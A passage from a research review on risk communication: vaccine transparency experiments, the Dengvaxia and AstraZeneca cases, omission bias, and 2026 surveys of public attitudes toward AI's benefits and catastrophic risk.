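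Pauer and colleagues then looked for another explanation in an exploratory analysis, whose details they had not planned in advance. They found that trust mattered a little more to people who felt they had too little personal control over a hazard, but only for hazards that people encountered often. Nobody has yet experienced an AI catastrophe, so this finding gives little reason to expect trust to matter more for that risk, even though individuals would have almost no control over it.

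### When people distrust the promiser

In Siegrist's model, distrust makes people expect less benefit and more danger. If so, a promise of cures from a distrusted company would do little to raise tolerance, because people would not believe it. This matters for AI because many people distrust the leaders of AI companies. However, none of these studies changed how much people trusted a company before giving them a promise to read, so the prediction remains untested.

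The model also assumes that the institution is reassuring people. Pauer and colleagues point out that when authorities warn of a danger, trusting them can make people judge the risk to be higher. A frontier developer that promises cures and warns of catastrophe sends both kinds of message. People who trust the developer may believe both, and then either accept the risk, like the risk-tolerant supporters of engineered medicines, or decide that it is too great. People who distrust the developer may dismiss the promise as advertising but take the warning seriously, since companies seldom gain by calling their own products dangerous. Or they may dismiss the warning too, as a boast about how powerful the product is.

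Whether trust in a developer should lower people's estimate of the danger depends on what the trust is based on. A developer's record of controlling its systems is much stronger evidence about the risk than its record of delivering useful products, because a company can be good at finding drugs and careless about security. If an AI system produces a treatment as valuable as insulin, people may come to trust the developer in general and worry less about its next system.

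Letting governments decide may not restore trust if they have an interest in the outcome. Gaskell found that Europeans doubted regulators' impartiality when the same governments were promoting biotechnology as industrial policy. Governments that regulate AI while courting investment in it invite the same doubt. In Cambridge, residents who distrusted Harvard's scientists did not have to rely on their assurances, because a board with no stake in the research had questioned experts from both sides and set its own conditions.

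## Vaccines: what disclosing harms does to acceptance and trust

The Cambridge board spent months hearing about the dangers of recombinant DNA before it agreed to the research. People deciding about a vaccine usually read a leaflet, so a health authority has to choose which harms to mention and how plainly to describe them. Officials may worry that people who read about side effects will refuse the vaccine. Vaccines are a good way to test this because trials and medical records show fairly accurately how much illness a vaccine prevents and how often it harms someone.

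### Vague, open and balanced messages

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Americans and Danes. Participants read about a fictional vaccine. Some read a vague, reassuring text that called it "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable". Others read specific facts, either favourable or unfavourable. In the unfavourable version, the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine.

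In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns compare responses to unfavourable facts about a vaccine with responses to vague reassurance. The unfavourable facts made people less willing to take the vaccine, but the paper describes them as barely more damaging to willingness than the vague text. People who read the facts also trusted the health authorities more than those who read the vague text. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance either, and its readers were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

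The drop in acceptance is a weak argument against openness, because people who learn that a vaccine works less well than a flu vaccine have a reason to want it less. Michael Bang Petersen makes a similar point in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. He calls this hesitancy "reason-based" and says authorities can still explain why the vaccine may be worth having.

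The gain in trust is harder to interpret because, as Kerr, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, the experiment had no group that read nothing. Openness may have raised trust, or vagueness may have lowered it. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey that fits the second possibility. Of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35 per cent said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61 per cent of that group felt that key information was missing. But some of them may have already distrusted vaccines and blamed the communication afterwards.

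Disclosing a vaccine's harms may barely reduce acceptance when the facts about the vaccine are good. In January 2021, Kerr and colleagues randomly assigned 2,097 British adults to read one of four texts about COVID-19 vaccines, or nothing. One text was a table of results from a real trial, in which 90.1 per cent of vaccinated people aged 18 to 64 had pain at the injection site, against 18.8 per cent of those who received a placebo. Of the people who read the table, 84.4 per cent said they would get vaccinated, compared with 86.9 per cent of those who read nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers of the table also felt better informed.

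Readers estimated that vaccines cause mild or moderate side effects in about 2,700 of every 10,000 people, compared with an estimate of about 1,800 from those who had read nothing. Yet readers were no more concerned about side effects. They had learned that the harm was more common than they thought and were still willing to accept it. Even their higher estimate was far too low if a sore arm counts as a side effect, so some readers probably didn't count it or didn't take in the figure they had read.

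These harms were mostly minor, and nearly nine in ten people wanted the vaccine without reading anything. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an authority tells a skeptical public about a serious danger.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared balanced texts with persuasive ones. In the first experiment, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults read one of two texts on COVID-19 vaccines. The persuasive text came from the National Health Service website and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The balanced text added trial results, the frequency of side effects and what scientists did not yet know. On average, the two texts led to equal trust and equal willingness to get vaccinated. People who doubted the vaccines found the balanced text more trustworthy, while the most enthusiastic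 14 per cent slightly preferred the persuasive one.

The second experiment asked 1,034 people about a new nuclear power station. Readers rated the balanced text as more trustworthy than the persuasive text, which used arguments from government documents (4.92 versus 4.70 on a seven-point scale), but those who read the persuasive text supported the power station significantly more. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised it or the balanced text lowered it.

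The nuclear result is probably more relevant to AI than the vaccine result, because a country decides on a power station collectively, while each person decides on a vaccine for themselves. It suggests a developer who praises benefits and leaves out dangers might gain support even though people trust the message less. But the difference in trust was small, and participants read only one text from an unnamed source. People who hear from the same company for years, and can compare its claims with what happens, might react more strongly.

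### When bad news follows a confident claim

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested what happens when an official's figure turns out to be too optimistic. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60 per cent effective. The other read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40 per cent.

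Before the bad news, the two groups were equally willing to take the vaccine and trusted the representative equally. Afterwards, willingness and trust fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had heard the confident claim, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The resulting gap between the groups was clear for trust but not quite statistically significant for willingness.

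The more cautious representative had been wrong too, since the new figure of 40 per cent was also outside the range of 50 to 70. People seem to have forgiven this error more easily because the representative had admitted that the data were limited. The cautious announcement also used words such as "hopefully" and "may", so the range itself may not have made the difference.

Stedtnitz and colleagues tested the effect of the range alone in a larger experiment with 2,165 people in the UK. Everyone saw the same estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, either with or without a range around it. They later learned that the true figure was at the bad end of that range. After this news, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to take the vaccine than people who had seen only the estimate.

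For safety, the benefit was smaller and not quite significant. The estimated rate of serious side effects had tripled, from 2 to 6 in 10,000, but 36 per cent of the people who had seen only the first figure said the vaccine was as safe as they had expected, perhaps because both numbers seemed tiny. A frontier developer could cite this experiment to support giving a range for the benefits of AI, but the case for giving a range for the danger is weaker, at least as a way to keep people's confidence.

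Expressing doubt can also reduce trust and acceptance when the evidence doesn't justify the doubt. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, stopped stating that vaccines do not cause autism and began to stress uncertainty about a link. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the CDC's old text, its new text or neither. Readers of the new text judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the agency less.

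### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

Dengue is a mosquito-borne viral disease with no specific treatment. According to *Dengvaxia controversy* (Fatima and Syed, 2018), researchers had been looking for a vaccine for about six decades when the French company Sanofi developed the first one, Dengvaxia. The Philippines stood to benefit greatly because it reports more dengue cases than any other country in the World Health Organization's Western Pacific region.

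In April 2016 the Philippine health department began vaccinating schoolchildren in the regions with the most dengue. Some doctors warned that year that the vaccine might harm children who had never had the disease, but the programme went ahead. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* reports that more than 830,000 children received at least one dose.

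In November 2017 Sanofi announced that Dengvaxia could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never been infected with dengue before vaccination. A second dengue infection is often worse than the first, and the vaccine may act like a first infection. Researchers estimate that 80 to 85 per cent of the children had already been infected, which would leave roughly 125,000 to 166,000 who had not. The programme had not tested children's blood before vaccinating them, so most parents could not tell which group their child was in. The government suspended the programme.

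Heidi Larson, who directs the Vaccine Confidence Project in London, had data from 2015 on Filipinos' views of vaccines in general, and her team surveyed 1,500 people again in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe had fallen from 82 to 21 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed that they are effective had fallen from 82 to 22 per cent (Medical Xpress, 2018). These figures exclude people who agreed less strongly, so they don't mean that four in five Filipinos had come to think vaccines dangerous.

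Fewer Filipinos then got vaccinated. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television coverage, links this decline to later outbreaks of measles and polio. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, which covers 2015 to 2019, found that confidence had begun to recover but remained below its 2015 level.

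Sanofi and the health department deserve some of the blame because they introduced a new vaccine on a huge scale before anyone had established whether it was safe for children without earlier infections. A parent who had heard only about the protection it offered would reasonably have felt misled.

But politics and the media probably did more to turn distrust of one vaccine into distrust of all of them. A new president had taken office between the launch and the announcement, and Larson told VOA that people used the scandal to attack the previous government. Most other countries responded to the same announcement by changing guidelines and labels. Many Filipinos also blamed the vaccine whenever a vaccinated child was hospitalized with or died of dengue. Dengvaxia only partly protects children who have already had dengue, so some vaccinated children would have fallen ill anyway.

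The comparison with other countries is imperfect, because few had given Dengvaxia to so many children. Confidence in vaccines also fell sharply in Indonesia between 2015 and 2018, so a collapse on this scale can have other causes. Without a survey from just before the announcement, nobody can tell precisely how much of the fall in the Philippines came from the broken promise and how much from the political fight. I think the broken promise gave people a good reason to distrust Dengvaxia, while the political fight explains most of the lost confidence in older vaccines with long safety records. If the health department had disclosed the unresolved risk at the launch, its opponents would have had less to expose.

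### Comparing a benefit and a harm in one unit

In early 2021 regulators found that the AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19 could, very rarely, cause dangerous blood clots. *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), by statisticians at the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication in Cambridge, used charts to help people weigh this risk against the vaccine's benefits. For every 100,000 vaccinated people, the charts compared the number who would get the clots with the number of intensive care admissions for COVID-19 that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. The table gives both figures for an infection rate of 2 in 10,000, roughly the British rate that March, and adds the ratio between them.

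| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Cases of clots caused | Admissions prevented per case of clots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 26 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 71 |

The benefit was about 70 times the harm for people in their sixties, but the harm was slightly larger than the benefit for people in their twenties. That same day, Britain's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 get a different vaccine where possible.

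For people in their twenties, whether the vaccine's benefit outweighed the risk of clots depended on how much COVID-19 was around. In the chart for a medium level of infection, the vaccine prevented 2.2 admissions per 100,000 people in this age group, twice the number of clot cases. If the benefit rises in proportion to infections, admissions prevented would equal clot cases at an infection rate of about 2.75 in 10,000 (2 × 1.1 ÷ 0.8). The European Union's medicines regulator, EMA (2021), also compared the risk of clots with the vaccine's benefits at different ages and infection rates.

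The result also depended on the period covered. The benefit grows for as long as the vaccine protects against infection, but the clots usually occur within weeks of a dose. If infections had stayed at the March rate and protection had lasted, counting 32 weeks instead of 16 would have doubled the benefit for people in their twenties to 1.6 admissions prevented, more than the 1.1 cases of clots.

The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication compared the clots with intensive care because the two seemed about equally serious. The charts left out milder side effects and any protection for other people, though later versions noted these omissions on the graphic itself. The charts are an example of a clear comparison, but finding out how such a comparison affects acceptance or trust would require an experiment.

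### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

A 35-year-old could understand from the chart that the vaccine prevents three times as many emergencies as it causes and still refuse it. One possible reason is omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action.

In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but kill some children itself. Someone who wanted only to give a child the best chance of survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. But many participants insisted on a much lower risk, and some would accept no risk at all.

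People were even more reluctant when they learned that only certain susceptible children could die from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify those children. Parents in the Philippines were in a similar situation after the 2017 announcement, except that their children had already received the vaccine.

Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the way Ritov and Baron collected answers had exaggerated omission bias, and they found little sign of it in their own experiments. If a question makes it easy to answer with a number below 10 but not above it, careless answers will pull the average down and look like a reluctance to act. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new experiments that still showed omission bias. They also found that some people have the opposite bias and prefer to act.

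Even where the tendency exists, it may not be a mistake. A parent may feel more responsible for a death they caused than for one they failed to prevent, and the same distinction is common in ordinary morality and in law. A parent may also suspect that the official estimate of the vaccine's risk is too low and want a margin for error.

People who demand that AI's expected harm be far smaller than its expected benefit may be showing omission bias, because they give more weight to harm from building AI than to deaths from diseases that AI might have cured. But their position is easier to defend than that of the parent in the experiment. The parent was choosing for a child who would face one danger or the other, whereas many of the people a developer endangers may have no disease for AI to cure.

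### Why AI is a harder case

Regulators could estimate the rate of clots because doctors had reported cases and health services knew roughly how many people had received the vaccine. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so a developer could only give a range of expert estimates. A chart comparing those estimates with a forecast of lives saved would make both look much more certain than they are.

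Each clot also harmed one person, and anyone who refused the vaccine avoided that risk. Once doctors noticed the clots, regulators could warn patients about the symptoms and change the advice for younger people. Even in the Philippines, the health department could stop the programme. People could not opt out of an AI catastrophe or correct the mistake afterwards.

None of these experiments disclosed a danger nearly as large as human extinction. In most of them, openness reduced acceptance only slightly when the facts were reassuring. An honest account of catastrophic AI risk might alarm people far more than a sore arm or a rare clot, and that alarm might reduce support for AI development. When a vaccine does much more good than harm, every refusal is a loss to public health. But people still disagree about whether AI's benefits are worth the danger, so a fall in support after an honest warning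 may be the right response.

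## What surveys and experiments show about AI

Researchers have also asked people how they feel about AI's dangers and the benefits developers promise. American pollsters did so repeatedly in 2026, and researchers in Germany and elsewhere compared how people rate AI's risks and benefits. Researchers have run fewer experiments than surveys on attitudes toward AI.

### American opinion in 2026

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June about the increased use of AI in daily life. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited. The more concerned group outnumbered the more excited group by more than five to one, compared with about two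 to one when Pew first asked in November 2021. The 2021 question included a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the new wording may explain a little of the change.

Pew's question is about daily life, and someone could be concerned about chatbots in schools without having thought about extinction. Quinnipiac University asked about catastrophe directly: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73 per cent were concerned (38 per cent very and 35 per cent somewhat), while 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

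Most Americans evidently take the possibility of extinction seriously, but the 73 per cent figure doesn't show how likely they think it is. People may be very concerned about a 1 per cent chance of extinction because so much is at stake, or may not worry about a 20 per cent chance because they have decided not to worry about things they can't change. The words "could potentially" also cover outcomes that people think are unlikely.

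In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. When Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, 86 per cent were in favour and 9 per cent were against.

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, from 24 to 28 September. In it, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right, and 8 per cent too slowly. This was not just a reaction to that month's news, because Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 per cent already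 said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

### Expecting benefits and fearing harm

Many of the same Americans expect AI to bring large benefits. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same week, describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI. Yet most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and the public wanted development slowed but not stopped.

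Roser included only surveys with random samples, which excludes polls like YouGov's, whose respondents sign up to a panel. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more enthusiastic about technology than average, so such polls could show somewhat more optimism than the public feels.

The developers' promises have at least reached people. In May, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults what uses of AI they thought AI companies were trying to encourage. Seventy-one per cent thought the companies wanted AI to produce scientific and medical advances, and 78 per cent thought they wanted it to give the companies more power. Respondents answered yes or no to each, and the two figures add up to 149 per cent, so at least 49 per cent must have said yes to both.

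Concern about AI rose while these promises were circulating. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 per cent. The figure was 53 per cent in September. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI grew from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026.

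Promised benefits do not seem to suppress fear of AI strongly. The public has heard for years about the cures AI might bring, yet half of Americans in the Rutgers survey were worried about it. Daily users were almost as worried, at 48 per cent. Some of them may use AI because their job requires it and get little out of it, but the gap would probably still be larger if enjoying a benefit did much to remove worry.

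The promises could easily have had a weaker effect, because no poll can measure how concerned Americans would be if nobody had promised them anything. The 73 per cent whom Quinnipiac found concerned about human survival might have been 80 per cent without the promises, or still 73. The rise in concern doesn't rule out such an effect, since accidents and warnings may have raised concern more than the promises lowered it.

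The promises may also have had little effect because few people fully believe them. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 34 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and 57 per cent thought the opposite. A Quinnipiac University Poll in March found Americans divided about AI's effect even on health care, where developers promise most. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier. If a developer won more trust, or delivered a cure, the same promises might reduce fear more than they do now.

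The overall percentages in Quinnipiac's September poll don't show whether the people who expect the most good from AI fear catastrophe least. In the poll, 34 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm in their lives and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, so between 7 and 34 per cent must have given both answers. At the low end of that range, about four in five optimists would be unconcerned about survival, and at the high end all of them would be concerned. Only a breakdown of the answers by person could narrow the range.

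### How closely judged risk follows judged benefit

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany compared each person's views of risk and benefit. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

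*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Among the public, people who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64. Among the experts, the correlation was −0.30. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only the public, shows the same pattern when comparing statements about AI instead of people. Across its 71 statements, average perceived risk and average perceived benefit had a correlation of −0.52.

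The correlation between perceived risk and benefit across people may be partly due to which statements each person happened to draw. Someone who drew statements about criminals and surveillance would report higher risk and lower benefit than someone who drew statements about health and innovation, even if the two had identical opinions. But the experts drew their statements in the same way, so this can't explain why the relationship was twice as strong among the public.

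These correlations can't show that hopes lower fears, because distrust of technology could explain both ratings. Members of the public who thought the developments more likely saw slightly more risk in AI (0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14), which suggests that another factor also affects the ratings. Perhaps these people expected more powerful AI, in which case a convincing promise of cures could make some listeners more afraid.

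The table shows average ratings for four of the statements, rounded to whole numbers, with the public's rating before the experts'.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20, −76 | 42, 31 | −43, −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18, −24 | 57, 44 | −46, −51 |
| helps to solve complex social problems | 6, 12 | 28, 23 | 2, 16 |
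| drives cars independently | 69, 60 | 36, −11 | 4, 50 |

On average, the public leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, while the experts leaned against it. Both groups thought the destruction of humanity unlikely, but the experts were much more sure of this.

Some of these answers are hard to take at face value. Anyone who pictured AI destroying humanity should have rated its overall value as low as possible, but the public's average was only −43. The public also rated AI's supervision of private life as riskier (67) than the end of humanity (42). Perhaps some people rated the risk as low because they thought it wouldn't happen, and others clicked through without picturing it. Only about 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each statement. Even these ratings of specific catastrophes are therefore a poor guide to how people judge catastrophic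 AI risk.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much judged risk and benefit each contributed to people's overall view. For the public, each extra point of benefit went with a 0.70-point rise in overall value, and each extra point of risk went with a 0.36-point fall. A 10-point rise in judged benefit would therefore offset a rise of about 19 points in judged risk. For the experts, the weights were 0.62 and 0.20, so the same rise in benefit would offset a rise of about 32 points in risk.

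For the question about value, people rated whether a development would be positive or negative if it happened, not whether anyone should be allowed to bring it about. Their answers therefore don't show that the public will put up with a lot of danger if the benefits are good enough. Benefit may also outweigh risk in this calculation partly because the questions about benefit and value were almost the same. "Useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing, and the public's answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.87.

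The experts differed from the public on every measure. Averaged over all the statements, they saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). This may be because they know more about what AI can do, or because they make their careers in it. Either way, the people who build AI may be poor judges of how much risk the public would accept for its benefits, because they see less risk and more benefit than the public does and give the risk less weight.

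People in different countries may also weigh AI's risks and benefits differently. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave the same statements to 60 people from China and 52 from Germany. The Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (4 against 18) and more benefit (22 against 7). They also gave risk and benefit almost equal weight in their overall view (0.46 and 0.48), whereas the Germans gave benefit about twice the weight of risk.

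The researchers recruited these participants through friends and colleagues, and most were young and had degrees. Each statement had only about a dozen raters from each country, which produced some strange results. For example, the German group rated AI that increases social justice among the riskiest developments. The comparison is a reason for caution in applying American or German findings elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of what the Chinese public thinks.

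None of these surveys varied what people read about AI. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its potential benefits. People who saw the catastrophe headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but stayed just as worried about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

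Only the headlines about benefits resemble a developer's promise. But Hoes and Gilardi wanted to test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, and their main conclusions are about the warnings, not about whether good news makes people less afraid. Their study is strong evidence that a few headlines can raise concern about an AI catastrophe. Cheerful headlines may not lower that concern by as much, because in the experiments on nuclear power, gas and food preservatives, texts about benefits changed people's judgments of risk far less than texts about risks did.

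An experiment would need to be large to detect such a drop. Suppose 73 per cent of people are concerned about human survival without a promise and 70 per cent are concerned after reading one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 3,500 people in each group. A 5-point drop would require about 1,300 in each group. An experiment with a few hundred people could easily miss an effect that would change the minds of millions across the United States.

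Promises of benefit probably lower people's general ratings of AI's risk a little. Ratings of AI's benefits and risks are strongly linked in Germany, and experiments on older technologies found that risk ratings dropped by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Promises have not been shown to lower people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. A large drop seems unlikely, because Americans who have heard the promises are still very worried.

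### Whether promises draw attention away from catastrophe

Quinnipiac's respondents may not have been thinking about human survival until the interviewer mentioned it. When people choose their own worries, they seem to rank catastrophe lower. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, said his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said he didn't know where AI was going to land. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites American research from 2023 that found most people worried more about concrete problems such as lost jobs than about extinction.

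Even people thinking of catastrophe may not mean AI escaping control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents doing so by themselves.

Catastrophe's low place on the list has simpler explanations than the promised benefits of AI. A truck driver can picture a self-driving truck more easily than the end of the world, and is more likely to encounter one. Someone who has thought carefully about extinction and considers it very unlikely will also rank it below unemployment, without having been distracted by promises. If promises of cures were crowding out people's fears about AI, one would expect them to crowd out the fear of unemployment as well.

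Hoes and Gilardi's result also counts against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people can think about only one AI issue at a time. Participants who were warned about catastrophe did not worry less about bias or misinformation. Good news might still work differently from a second piece of bad news, perhaps by making people feel there is nothing to look into. Participants also rated concerns the researchers had named, not ones that came to mind unprompted.

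AI developers have recently been warning of the danger themselves. Ortutay and Sanders point out that by the autumn of 2026, even leaders of companies developing frontier models were calling for a slowdown. Anyone who follows the news will have heard both promises and warnings from the same people, so polls from this period are a poor test of how promises alone would affect public tolerance for the risk.

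There is little evidence either way on whether promised benefits distract the public from catastrophic AI risk. This is the least studied of the three effects, although an experiment to test it would be cheap.

### Wanting to use AI and wanting to control it

Americans seem to tolerate AI that frightens them. Quinnipiac asked people what American AI companies should do about the pace of development and gave them four options. Thirty per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose slowing down. Since 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, at least 43 per cent were concerned but did not choose stopping. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, and at least a fifth of them did not choose stopping either.

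This looks like tolerance in HSE's sense, but people largely don't trust that someone is controlling the risk, and the benefit may not be why they put up with it. Some may think slowing down would be enough to make AI safe, and others may not want China to get ahead. Some may feel powerless, like Britons who expected new reactors to be built whatever they thought. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

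An American survey from before ChatGPT gives a better idea of how perceived benefit affects attitudes toward AI. In May 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues asked 3,524 adults whether AI would benefit them and society, and then whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and government regulation of it (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2022). They repeated the questions for specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and weapons, after describing a benefit and a danger of each.

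People who expected more benefit from AI were much more willing to see it used, but their views on management and regulation differed far less from everyone else's. According to the paper's abstract, perceived benefit drives attitudes to AI's use "but not its governance". This is slightly too strong, because the results show a small effect on governance. City dwellers, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs expected more personal benefit from AI and were keener to use it, but they were also more likely to want it carefully managed and regulated.

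This combination makes sense. A patient who hopes to take a new drug has especially good reason to want it tested first. If the public thinks about AI in the same way, a promise of cures might persuade people to welcome AI while they continue to support safety rules.

But the finding has weaknesses. Nearly everyone approves of "careful management", so there was little disagreement for perceived benefit to explain. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also assumed that perceived benefit influences support rather than the reverse, which a survey taken at one time can't test. None of the uses they described could cause human extinction.

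Newer surveys are consistent with this result, though they did not repeat the test. In the Rutgers poll, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In the survey that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said this of promoting technological innovation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that many people agreed with both hopeful and fearful statements about AI. Their support for regulation depended largely on whether they thought existing rules went far enough.

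For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing or in war, then chose between two hypothetical proposals for regulating it. The proposals could differ in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

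People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56 per cent of the time and proposals that put innovation first roughly 44 per cent of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. These figures understate the preference, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim and people had to decide on other grounds. Assuming the researchers combined the features at random, people chose safety over innovation about six times in ten when the two competed directly. That is still far below the 86 per cent who told Quinnipiac they wanted safety standards even if they slowed AI development, so a yes-or-no question about such standards makes the public look more united than it is.

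The preference for safety was clearest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to be statistically significant, although Chinese participants were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general. No country's participants preferred innovation to safety overall, even though they had just read about AI's benefits. But because everyone read about the benefits, the experiment can't show whether people would have chosen safety more often if they hadn't. The benefits were also modest, such as relief from repetitive work rather than a cure for cancer.

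Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs prioritized safety less strongly than others. Like the gap between Brauner's experts and the German public, this suggests that people with the most influence over AI may be more willing to accept its risks than the people who would share them.

Apparently no one has published a study asking people what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for a stated benefit, such as a cure for most cancers. Pollsters have asked whether people are concerned, whether development should slow down and whether safety should come before innovation, but none of these questions produces a probability.

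The evidence so far suggests that many people accept the continued development of AI even though they think it could threaten human survival, and that those who expect more benefit from AI are more willing to see it used. There is little evidence that the benefits make people willing to give up safety rules, and no study has measured how much extra risk they would accept for a promise of cures. An American who would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe for a cancer cure and one who would accept a 1-in-20 chance could both tell Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned and wanted AI companies to slow down.

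## How much catastrophic risk could the benefits justify

We need some idea of what the benefits are worth before we can say that someone tolerates too much or too little catastrophic AI risk. Economists and philosophers have calculated the highest risk at which the benefits would still leave people better off on average. Their answers range from almost nothing to 97 per cent, depending on what they assume AI will deliver and whose interests they count.

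### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as people use it, but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to run it. They survive with probability e^(−δT), in which case their consumption rises permanently from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

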